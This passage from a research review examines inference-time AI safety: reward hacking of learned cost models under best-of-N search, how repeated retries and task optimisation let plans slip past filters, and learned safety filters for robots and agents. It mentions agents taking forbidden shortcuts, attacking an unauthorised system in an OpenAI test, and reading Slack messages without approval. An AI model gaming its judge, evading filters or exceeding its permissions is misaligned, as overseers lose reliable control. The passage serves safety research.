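Best-of-20 generates 20 answers and scores each with a reward model and a cost model, for 40 evaluations. Token-by-token guidance can need far more. If ARGS considers 50 candidates for each token of a 200-token answer, it has to score 10,000 fragments, which takes 20,000 evaluations if both models score each one. This is why ARGS took more than a minute per response in Ji and colleagues' tests.

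Chittepu and colleagues avoided most of this computation in CD-Q by training each value function to score every possible next token in a single pass, so a 200-token answer needs 200 passes through each value function, regardless of the number of candidate tokens.

InferenceGuard can also run much faster than in the main tests. In a separate measurement on Beaver with 32 samples, it took 2.0 seconds per prompt (1.3 to generate text and 0.7 to score it) and kept 99.2% of responses within budget. With 64 samples, it took 4.1 seconds and kept 99.6% within budget. Best-of-32 with a budget took 1.4 seconds, but only 88.1% of its responses were safe.

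The reward and cost models also take up memory. If each is as large as the language model, all three together need roughly three times the memory of the language model alone. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) report the same problem in *Attention Misses Visual Risk* for defences of models that read images, where an external reward model adds substantial compute and memory. If small reward and cost models were good enough, they would add proportionally less to the requirements of a very large language model.

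Best-of-N also makes users wait, because it can't show anything until it has finished and scored all the candidates. Mudgal and colleagues point out that choosing block by block lets the system display text as it goes. This gives up some safety, because the system can't take back an already displayed block that turns out to begin a harmful answer.

Steering with best-of-N avoids only the reinforcement learning step of Safe RLHF, which Chittepu and colleagues ran on four A100 GPUs. Both methods still need a reward model and a cost model, which the team trained on two A100s. Calibration required 40,000 sampled answers, after which recalculating λ on 10,000 random resamples took about two minutes.

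## What goes wrong when a learned cost is optimised?

A cost model that is right about most answers can still be wrong about the one a search selects. The search picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, which may be low because the candidate is harmless or because the model has underestimated its cost. As the system searches harder, more of its choices result from such errors. This problem, called overoptimisation, affects planning as well as fine-tuning because both look for outputs that the same cost model scores well. A planner that relies on a learned world model can also exploit errors in that model's predictions.

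### Why the best score is inflated

Even random errors make the winning score misleading. Suppose the true harm of a model's answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the predicted cost is the true harm plus an independent error of the same size. If both follow a normal distribution, choosing the lowest predicted cost among N answers gives these averages:

| N | Predicted cost | True harm |
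|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.46 | −0.73 |
| 16 | −2.50 | −1.25 |
| 100 | −3.55 | −1.77 |
| 1,000 | −4.58 | −2.29 |

Half of the apparent improvement is luck, and the gap between prediction and truth widens as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

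This inflation matters little if the system only needs to rank answers, because the selected answer is still safer than a typical one. It matters more when answers must stay below a fixed limit. If the limit is −2, the best of 16 answers seems to pass comfortably, but its true harm averages −1.25, which is over the limit.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula. The share of the predicted improvement that is real equals the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the variances of the true values and the errors. If the errors have nine times the variance of the true values, only 10% of the predicted improvement is real. Under this formula, the true value still never gets worse as the score improves. It did get worse in the paper's experiments, so random noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

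### When more search makes answers worse

A judge may also score some kinds of bad answer very highly. Suppose that out of every 1,000 answers a model gives to some prompt, 500 are useless and score 0, 499 are good and score 1, and one is dangerous but scores 2 by mistake. Best-of-N returns the dangerous answer whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 1.6% of the time with 16 samples, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The system is much better than the model alone with 16 samples, since it almost always avoids the useless answers, but much worse with 1,000.

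Gao and colleagues measured this with real reward models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the "gold" standard instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

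The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The curves that fitted best were

gold score under best-of-N = d × (a − b × d)

gold score under reinforcement learning = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a and b are positive numbers that depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a reflects how fast optimisation helps at the start, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, then tested its prediction at 60,000.

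For best-of-N, the gold score peaks when d is a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, the gold score is 0.90 with 16 samples, peaks at 1 with about 148, and falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples. The inefficiency of best-of-N protects it from losing the gain sooner, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

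Better search methods remove this protection. Choosing block by block moves much further from the reference model for the same number of samples, and LeCun's step-by-step improvement of a single representation could move further still. That would be a clear gain if the cost model were perfect, but when it is imperfect, an efficient search also more quickly finds bad outputs that the model fails to penalise.

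The comparison with reinforcement learning does not favour planning either. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. But at equal proxy scores, Gao and colleagues found that the two methods gave much more similar results, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

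Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. A cost model may similarly learn that short answers are safe, which could explain why Alpaca's answers became so short when only a cost model steered it.

The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so these experiments leave out any gap between what annotators choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also thought their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the judge, which the systems they tested could not do.

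### Finding the point to stop

If the true score peaks and then falls, a developer could look for the peak and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues call this peak the hacking threshold. They argue, in a theorem about methods such as best-of-N, that as the system optimises harder, the average true score either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They call reward hacking "inevitable", but the theorem also allows the true score to rise throughout, which would involve no hacking.

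The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which seems too broad. Suppose the top 0.01% of answers by score are good, the rest of the top 1% are bad, the next 9% are good and everything below is bad. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 9% of the time with one sample, 70% with 20, only 8% with 300 and nearly always with 100,000, so average quality rises, falls and rises again as N grows. It is still reasonable to expect a single peak when quality varies more simply with the score, but developers shouldn't assume one.

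Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the peak, HedgeTune, can adjust either the number of samples or how strictly the system follows the scores. To adjust strictness, they use soft best-of-N, which selects each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). Their λ corresponds to 1/β in RLHF's formula, not to the weight placed on harm. When λ is zero the choice is random, and at very high values the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. The rule for soft best-of-N is to raise λ as long as higher-scoring answers still tend to be better among those the system is picking, and to stop when that correlation reaches zero.

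A controlled test used 60,000 generated answers to one prompt and a proxy that was correct except at the top of its range, where better scores meant worse answers. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from about 50 samples onwards. This is expected because the best-scoring of 50 answers falls in the top 5% about 92% of the time.

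They also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They tested these proxies on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. The same hacking appeared in some of these runs, and tuning avoided it. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting ignored the proxy.

HedgeTune needs the true scores of a sample of answers, which is a demanding requirement for safety. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger judge that needs too much compute to run on every candidate. This is practical, but a developer with such a judge could also run it once on each selected answer. The calibration also finds the setting that is best on average, while the right amount of search may differ between prompts. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* points out that it may be impossible to know where overoptimisation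 begins for an individual prompt. With fine-tuning, the developer can test the optimised model before releasing it. A planner runs a new search for every request, so some of its worst errors may appear only in use.

### Low average error is not enough

Developers usually train and test a judge on ordinary answers from the reference model. Low average error on those answers doesn't guarantee good results after a search. In the example with one dangerous answer in 1,000, suppose that answer's true value is 0. The judge is then off by 2 on it and exactly right on the other 999, so its average squared error is only 0.004. Best-of-1,000 still returns the dangerous answer most of the time.

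Huang and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Let ε² be the average squared error on the reference model's answers, and let C measure coverage, meaning how much likelier an ideal policy makes its answers than the reference model does, on average. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the loss from best-of-N compared with the ideal policy is at most

C/N + √(N × ε²)

As the system draws more samples, the first part shrinks because the system is more likely to find a good answer, but the second grows because it is also more likely to find an error. Even with the best N, the guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), and in some cases best-of-N can do no better. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times larger.

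Huang and colleagues prove that any algorithm, however much computing power it has, loses at least a quarter of √(C × ε²) in some cases. With a C of 20 and the same error (ε²) of 0.004, that is about 0.07 on a scale where a good answer is worth 1. Only a more accurate judge or a reference model with better coverage can remove this loss, so more planning won't help.

#### Rare, very large errors

RLHF relies partly on the KL penalty to keep a model from exploiting errors in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve.

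Suppose the reference model gives a worthless answer once in a million responses, and the reward model scores that answer at 10,000. Raising its frequency to once in a thousand increases the average reward by about 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, because the other 99.9% of the model's output barely changes, so the KL penalty hardly discourages a change that gives users nothing. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the original model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

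Best-of-N is less prone to this failure because it can make an answer at most N times more likely. With 16 samples, the worthless answer would appear at most 16 times in a million. A planner that adjusts its plan directly has no such limit unless the developer adds one.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty keeps improving the results. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On text from a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched automatically for strings with very high rewards. The best strings added little reward, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write them, so a model that used them 1% of the time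 would increase its average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of over 13.

Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with reward models like these, though Kwa and colleagues caution that future ones may have heavier tails. A developer can rule out the problem by capping the score, and cost models that output a probability of harm are already capped at 1. But a cap doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation, and the dangerous answer in the earlier example scored only 2.

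### How accurate are current judges?

*RewardBench 2* tests whether a judge can pick the correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them questions from real users that hadn't appeared in earlier benchmarks. The results for three well-known judges from 2025 were:

| Judge | Average | Safety | Factuality | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 96.7% | 84.6% | 66.3% |
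| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 88.1% | 75.5% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | 89.5% | 82.7% | 41.9% |

Safety was one of the easier subjects in the benchmark. Skywork's small reward model did better on it than either of the much larger general-purpose chat models. Newer judges may do even better, though researchers still use the benchmark, as in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

An accuracy of 96.7% means about 15 mistakes on the 450 safety prompts, which is respectable for ranking, but the test is fairly narrow. Each safety item contains one response that doesn't comply with the request and three that do, so a judge that always favoured refusals would probably score well. The test also measures whether a judge can pick the best of four responses, whereas enforcing a limit requires judging whether a single response is safe enough.

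More importantly for planning, the responses came from 20 models and some human writers, not from a search against the judge being tested. The benchmark therefore measures accuracy on fairly ordinary answers, and a judge can do well on those but still make rare errors that a search would find.

Benchmark accuracy is still useful for choosing a judge, at least for best-of-N sampling. *RewardBench 2* found that its scores correlated strongly with best-of-N results. The scores were less reliable for RLHF, where performance could drop sharply if the reward model came from a different model family than the model being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that the leading reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with RLHF results. This difference modestly favours inference-time use, because a developer can more easily predict which judge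 will work.

### What the remedies cost

The remedy that needs the least compute is to search less. In the example with the dangerous answer, drawing eight candidates gives a good answer 98.8% of the time and the dangerous one 0.8% of the time. But eight may be far too few for a prompt that the model rarely answers well. The number of samples determines both the chance of finding a good answer and the chance of finding an error, so a developer who uses plain best-of-N can't adjust one without the other.

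#### Pessimism

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. Ordinary RLHF aims to multiply each answer's probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant, where r is its score. Their method uses a multiplier that grows only in a straight line:

multiplier = max(0, (r − m) / β)

The cutoff m is set so that the new probabilities add up to one. In practice, the system draws a batch of answers to estimate m, then accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its multiplier and stops at the first acceptance. The method is pessimistic because it limits the effect of very high scores, particularly for rare answers, where the judge is most likely to be wrong.

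In the dangerous-answer example with β at 0.1, the exponential formula gives the dangerous answer 98% of the probability. The straight-line formula sets m at about 0.80, which gives the dangerous answer 1.2% and the good answers 98.8%. This is no better than best-of-8, but the result holds as more samples are drawn. Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed β, performance never falls below a guaranteed level as N grows. They also prove that with the right β, the method achieves the smallest loss any algorithm can guarantee, up to a constant.

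They tested it on school mathematics questions with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with using no reward model:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

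Pessimism prevented the damage from the weakest reward model but added nothing with the two strongest. Many of the differences across the tasks were not statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues used the best β for each comparison, which favours their method. The tests also measured correct answers rather than harm. Still, protection against a bad reward model is valuable for safety, since the developer may not know how bad the model is.

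The extra computation is moderate. Ignoring constants, reaching the best guarantee takes about 1/ε samples, while best-of-N takes about 1/ε^(2/3) to reach its own best guarantee, which is weaker. If ε is 0.01, that is 100 samples compared with about 22.

#### Several judges

An ensemble scores each answer with several cost models and can use the highest predicted cost. Suppose three models each miss 10% of dangerous answers. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. But models trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. If all three miss the same 5% of dangerous answers for a common reason, adding more models of the same kind can't bring the miss rate below 5%.

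Khalaf and colleagues list ensembles among several remedies that researchers have tried with "varying success", and note that all of them require more computation or estimates of additional quantities. Scoring with three judges takes three times the computation of scoring with one. If each judge wrongly rejects 1% of harmless answers, blocking every answer that at least one judge rejects could block up to 3% of harmless answers.

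#### New labels

More training data improves the judge, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran an experiment like Gao and colleagues' with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then measured the highest true score that best-of-N could reach with each proxy.

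That peak grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to this quantity, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by 12%, and going to a million raises it by another 10%. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both formulas imply strongly diminishing returns. The fit was slightly looser when about a third of the labels were wrong, but the trend was the same.

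According to the accompanying theory, the KL divergence allowed during search should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the dataset. The divergence of best-of-N grows with the logarithm of N, so a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can roughly double the number of samples. The theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent and normally distributed. It concerns average quality, so it gives little information about rare disasters.

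Labelling the answers that the search finds may be a better use of annotators' time. Aouad and colleagues fixed their comparisons in advance and left adaptive collection to future work. Gao and colleagues calculated that training in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add b × d × ln k to the final gold score under reinforcement learning, provided a and b stay the same and the distances from each round add up to d. Retraining is easier with a separate cost model, since the language model can stay the same. But someone has to find the cost model's errors first, because its scores don't reveal them.

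### Is a limit safer than a cost to minimise?

A system that minimises predicted cost keeps searching for lower scores after it has found an acceptable answer, and some of those scores will be wrong. If the system only has to keep predicted cost below a limit, it does not need to reduce the cost further once an answer passes.

If the system picks at random among the answers that pass, and half of the reference model's answers pass, no answer can become more than twice as likely as before, including those the judge wrongly approves. Searching longer doesn't change this. A very strict limit is riskier. If only 1% of answers pass, a wrongly approved answer can become 100 times as likely. Kwa and colleagues analyse the extreme case, where an answer passes only if its score exceeds a threshold that keeps rising. If the errors are independent of true quality and have sufficiently heavy tails, the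 answers that pass end up no better on average than ordinary ones. If the errors instead have sufficiently light tails, and true quality has no upper limit, the answers that pass keep improving on average.

Real systems rarely choose plans at random, because they are also optimised to do well at the task. Suppose 1% of an agent's possible plans take a forbidden shortcut, and a cost model catches 99% of these. One plan in 10,000 is then a shortcut that the model misses. If shortcuts are no better than other plans at achieving the task, the agent will choose a missed shortcut about 0.01% of the time, however many plans it compares. But if shortcuts are the most effective plans, an agent that picks the best of 1,000 will choose a missed shortcut 9.5% of the time, and one that picks the best of 10,000 will do so 63% of the time. Optimising the task reward is enough to cause this, even though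 the agent isn't trying to lower its predicted cost.

So a limit is much safer when harmful plans have no advantage at the task. They rarely have one when the task is to answer a question about cooking. But in OpenAI's test with a planted target, attacking the unauthorised system was a way to get an answer the agent could hardly get honestly. Agents that handle money, permissions or computer security are likely to face tasks often where a harmful plan has an advantage.

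Optimising under a limit also tends to produce plans close to that limit. A driver who wants to save time and must leave a gap of at least three seconds will tend to choose a gap of just over three. If the driver's estimate of the gap is equally likely to be too high or too low, the true gap will be less than three seconds almost half the time. A developer can add a margin, such as requiring a predicted gap of four seconds, but the driver will then pass up some safe opportunities to overtake.

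Retrying weakens a limit as well. Suppose a model produces only harmful answers to some prompt, and a filter misses 5% of them. If the system stops after one attempt, a harmful answer gets through 5% of the time. If it keeps generating until something passes, the chance rises to 14% after three attempts and 51% after 14, assuming the filter's errors are independent. The repeated attempts amount to an unintended search for answers that the filter misses. Returning a standard refusal after the first failure avoids this, but it also refuses some requests that a second attempt would have answered safely.

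## What has planning with learned constraints shown in robots and agents?

The closest tests of LeCun's proposal so far come from robotics. Researchers have built robots and simulated vehicles that predict the results of their actions and avoid those that would end badly. These methods work within limits, but most measure failure with a sensor or a simulator. The closest example to a cost learned from human judgement is a classifier trained on hand-labelled images of spilled sweets.

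### Planning towards a picture

The main demonstration of LeCun's kind of planner is a robot arm that runs on V-JEPA 2, a model he worked on at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict an abstract representation of the missing parts. The network learned how things tend to move, but not how a robot's actions affect them. They then froze it and trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The second network predicts the representation of the next frame from the current image, the arm's position and a proposed movement.

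A person sets the task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The cost of a plan is the distance between two representations, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers:

cost = ‖predicted state at the end of the plan − state in the photograph‖₁

The robot uses the cross-entropy method to find a plan with a low cost. It draws many random movements from a bell curve, predicts the result of each, keeps the best few and shifts the curve towards them. After ten rounds it makes the movement at the centre of the curve, takes a new picture and starts again. Planning each movement takes 16 seconds on one graphics card, with 800 samples per round. Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere takes up to 18 movements, or nearly five minutes of planning. A planner that used Cosmos, a model that generates video, needed four minutes for each movement with a tenth of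 the samples.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy that they had fine-tuned to imitate human operators and that acts without planning:

| Task | Planning with V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
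| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that a robot can plan in a learned representation, though the researchers helped it with the pick-and-place tasks by providing two extra photographs of intermediate stages. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In the timed comparison, the robot planned only one movement ahead.

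V-JEPA 2 doesn't test a guardrail cost learned from human judgement, or any other learned guardrail, because its cost contains only the distance to the goal. If a glass stood between the arm and the cup, knocking it over would raise the cost only as far as it made the result look less like the goal photograph. The planner does have one fixed limit, which keeps each movement under about 13 centimetres, but Assran and colleagues added it because the model had seen few large movements in training. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the robot plans without any task-specific training or reward.

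AMI Labs is continuing this line of work. Its world models are meant to understand the physical world the way a child or an animal does (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

### A planner with a cost limit

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) gave a planner a learned cost. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, its simulated robots have to reach targets, push boxes or press buttons without hitting obstacles. The simulator returns a cost whenever a robot touches something it shouldn't, and the world model learns to predict these costs along with rewards and camera images.

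At each step, the planner draws 500 candidate plans, each 15 steps long, and scales up the predicted cost of each plan to a whole episode:

episode cost = (predicted cost of the plan / 15) × number of steps in the episode

If enough plans fall below the limit, the planner keeps only those and ranks them by reward. Otherwise, it ranks all the plans by cost alone. It refines the best plans over six rounds, takes the first step and plans again. This is the stricter reading of LeCun's guardrails, in which better task performance can't make up for a high cost.

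A cost limit of zero didn't work for planning from camera images. The cost model sometimes predicted a very small cost even when the robot was completely safe, so a limit of zero could rule out every plan. Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 instead. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a constant prediction error of 0.002 per step would be enough to reach that limit.

Across five tasks with camera images, one version of SafeDreamer had 94.3% lower costs than LAMBDA, an earlier method that also uses a world model, and earned similar rewards. In a racing task, SafeDreamer's average cost per episode was 0.43, compared with 56.36 for an agent with no safety constraint, but its average reward was also lower, at 25.3 compared with 32.2.

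However, the version that achieved these figures uses the world model to improve a policy during training, then acts directly from the policy's weights without planning, because planning at every step is too slow for some uses. That makes it more like Safe RLHF than like LeCun's proposal. One version that does plan at every step earned more reward than the trained policy in a task with moving obstacles, possibly because it could predict where the obstacles were going. But in a box-pushing task, the trained policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, a trick that the planners had difficulty finding among their limited number of short plans.

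Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the simulator itself in place of a learned world model, so its predictions were exact. The planner still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, because it planned only 15 steps ahead and had no estimate of the costs after that.

### When failure can no longer be avoided

Control engineers account for what happens after a plan ends by identifying the states from which failure can still be avoided. If a car is travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop. Eight metres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. A filter that waits for a visible failure will therefore act too late.

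Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a mathematical method for finding these states. It starts with a margin, ℓ(s), which is positive when state s is acceptable and negative when it counts as a failure. For the car, the margin could be the distance to the wall. The value of a state is then

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max V(next state) }

where the maximum is over all the actions available. In other words, the value is the smallest margin the system will ever have from now on if it does everything it can to avoid failure. Twelve metres from the wall, the car can stop two metres short, so the value is 2. At 8 metres the value is negative.

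A safety filter predicts the state that a proposed action would lead to and looks up that state's value. If the value is above a small threshold, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the action that leads to the highest value, which for the car is full braking. The filter doesn't need information about the driver's goal, so it works with any driver.

An engineer can write down the equations for a car and a wall and calculate V exactly, but a robot in a kitchen has to avoid failures that are much harder to describe mathematically.

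### Learning what a spill looks like

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 runs, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 picked up the bag without a spill and 150 spilled sweets on the table. They trained a world model on the recordings, labelled by hand the images that showed a failure, and trained a classifier on these labels to supply the margin. They then used reinforcement learning inside the world model to produce the value function and the fallback policy. This method still depends on reinforcement learning, but uses it to train the filter and leaves the system it protects unchanged.

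Because of these labels, the experiment comes closer than the other robot experiments to testing a guardrail cost learned from human judgement. But the labellers only had to decide whether sweets had spilled, and people rarely disagree about that.

The filter worked well on the bag it was trained for. A deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter also didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in total with or without it. Because the filter used a learned value function, it had to predict only one step ahead, so it could check proposed movements 15 times a second, whereas V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to plan one.

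A simulated task compares the filter with training more directly. A robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. Its training had penalised knocking them over, but the robot still did so in 36% of 50 runs. The filter cut this to 20% and raised the share of safe, successful lifts from 64% to 80%. A rival filter, which estimated the risk of failure, reduced violations to 22% at its strictest setting, but the robot then failed to complete the task 70% of the time. One recording shows the advantage of looking ahead. The value function was negative by step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier detected a failure only at step 28, after they had fallen.

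Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned penalty might have made the original policy safer. Their result still shows that a learned constraint applied at inference time can improve on what training achieved, but a failure rate of one in five is far too high for a real kitchen.

#### Unfamiliar bags

The same filter prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours, but not from the stiffer bags of Classic or Peanut M&M's. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder encoded the bags similarly, but that the world model's predictions didn't carry over to a bag that moves differently.

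*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a remedy, a filter that intervenes when the value is low or when a measure of the world model's uncertainty passes a threshold. The filter therefore treats an unfamiliar action as a failure even if the model predicts that it will go well. This resembles LeCun's preference for judges that give unfamiliar answers a high cost by default. The filter depends on the measured uncertainty rising when the predictions are wrong, and a very low threshold would stop the robot from doing anything new. The model must also be able to predict the results of the fallback action.

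A developer who adds a constraint to these filters has to retrain the value function, because the new constraint changes which states are safe. This makes the filters harder to change than LeCun suggests when he describes communities adding their own guardrails.

### From robots to language-model agents

Pandya, Bland and colleagues apply the same theory to agents that run on language models in *From Refusal to Recovery*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They argue that most guardrails for such agents are misdirected. A typical guardrail blocks text that it classifies as harmful, but an agent can cause harm through a series of actions that each look reasonable. Blocking an action can also be unsafe. If an AI system is steering a car towards an obstacle and a guardrail blocks its next command, the car keeps going. Similarly, an agent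 that stops halfway through moving a database can leave neither copy complete.

One test uses a simulated shopping site. In one example, the cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the user's budget is $50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, first removed items that cost $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. It could then remove two more, which would leave two in the cart. But the cheapest two remaining items cost $16.99 and $34.00, or $50.99 together, so it could no longer meet the budget. The final bill was $118.98. To prevent this, a guardrail would have had to block the removal of the $14.47 item, even though removing it lowered the total and seemed to be what a user with a tight budget would want.

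Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, is a language model with about a billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train it to predict, for each possible action, how small the safety margin will get if ReGuard then acts as safely as it can. The margin is the budget minus the cart total in the shopping task, and the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge in a driving task. If the predicted margin for the agent's action is positive, the action goes ahead; otherwise, ReGuard substitutes a safer one. The same guardrail can protect several agents.

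ReGuard kept seven of eight shopping carts within budget, compared with four or five for the Llama models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also kept seven within budget with only a prompt. Eight carts are weak evidence, but GPT-4o's result suggests that a more capable agent may not need the guardrail for such a simple constraint.

#### Steering from a text description

The driving task is more informative. A car moves at constant speed among obstacles, and at each step the system reads a text description of the scene and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues first had each guardrail do all the steering:

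| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Single-action labels from that policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Single-action labels from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The second and fourth guardrails used the same training method, in which a judge scores one action at a time, so the large gap between them comes from the quality of the judge. This method worked very well when the labels came from a policy that could already avoid collisions, but badly when a language model had to estimate which actions were safe. ReGuard didn't need a judge because it learned from the collisions themselves. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and it might have done better with more time to reason.

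ReGuard wrongly rejected only 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible, but it missed 44% of the actions after which its own fallback would fail. The second error is more dangerous, and it occurred because ReGuard overestimated how well the fallback could recover.

They then used the guardrails as filters on three Llama models. For comparison, they trained a classifier, modelled on Meta's LlamaGuard, to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation just before a crash, which is impossible with a real car. The agents reached the goal no more often with the classifier than on their own, while ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. Adding a good recovery policy to the classifier hardly helped, because it flagged failures too late for the car to recover.

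#### Advice to a driver

In the last test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Its advice cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a second driver, who listened only to urgent advice, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. Pandya and colleagues put the correct direction in ReGuard's prompt, so the test measured how well it persuaded the driver, not whether it could choose the direction itself. With the second driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and wrote the direction in capitals. That was appropriate here, but the training objective measures only the distance to obstacles and road edges, so it wouldn't discourage ReGuard from exaggerating a danger to persuade the driver.

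### What the guarantees assume

In theory, a system that starts in a safe state and follows a safety filter never fails. This guarantee requires correct predictions, a correct definition of failure, a value function that accounts for everything that happens later, and a safe action to fall back on. Nakamura and colleagues say their filter has no formal guarantee because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

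#### An accurate world model

Predictions become less accurate as a plan gets longer, since each one builds on the last. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going seriously wrong, a 15-step plan has an 86% chance of avoiding a serious error. Planning again after every movement limits the effect of these errors.

Some software tasks are easier to predict than anything a robot does. An agent can try a database change on a copy and see exactly what happens, but it can't copy the internet or the people it messages. A simulated internet is an imperfect substitute, and Astra sometimes detected inaccuracies in UK AISI's simulation. For a chatbot, the next state of the world includes what the reader does with the answer, and no current world model can predict that reliably.

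The world model also needs examples of failure to learn from. Nakamura and colleagues could get theirs by spilling a bag of sweets 150 times. A company training a guardrail against leaks of medical records can't leak real ones, so it would have to rely on simulated leaks. Pandya and colleagues say that simulators with reliable signals of harm are still lacking in many areas where agents work.

#### A correct definition of failure

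Collisions and overspending are easy to measure, but it is often harder to measure whether an agent had permission, as with the Slack messages that Astra read without approval. A filter with a faulty definition of failure would steer the agent away from the wrong states. None of these experiments tried to define the harm an answer could cause.

#### A long enough horizon

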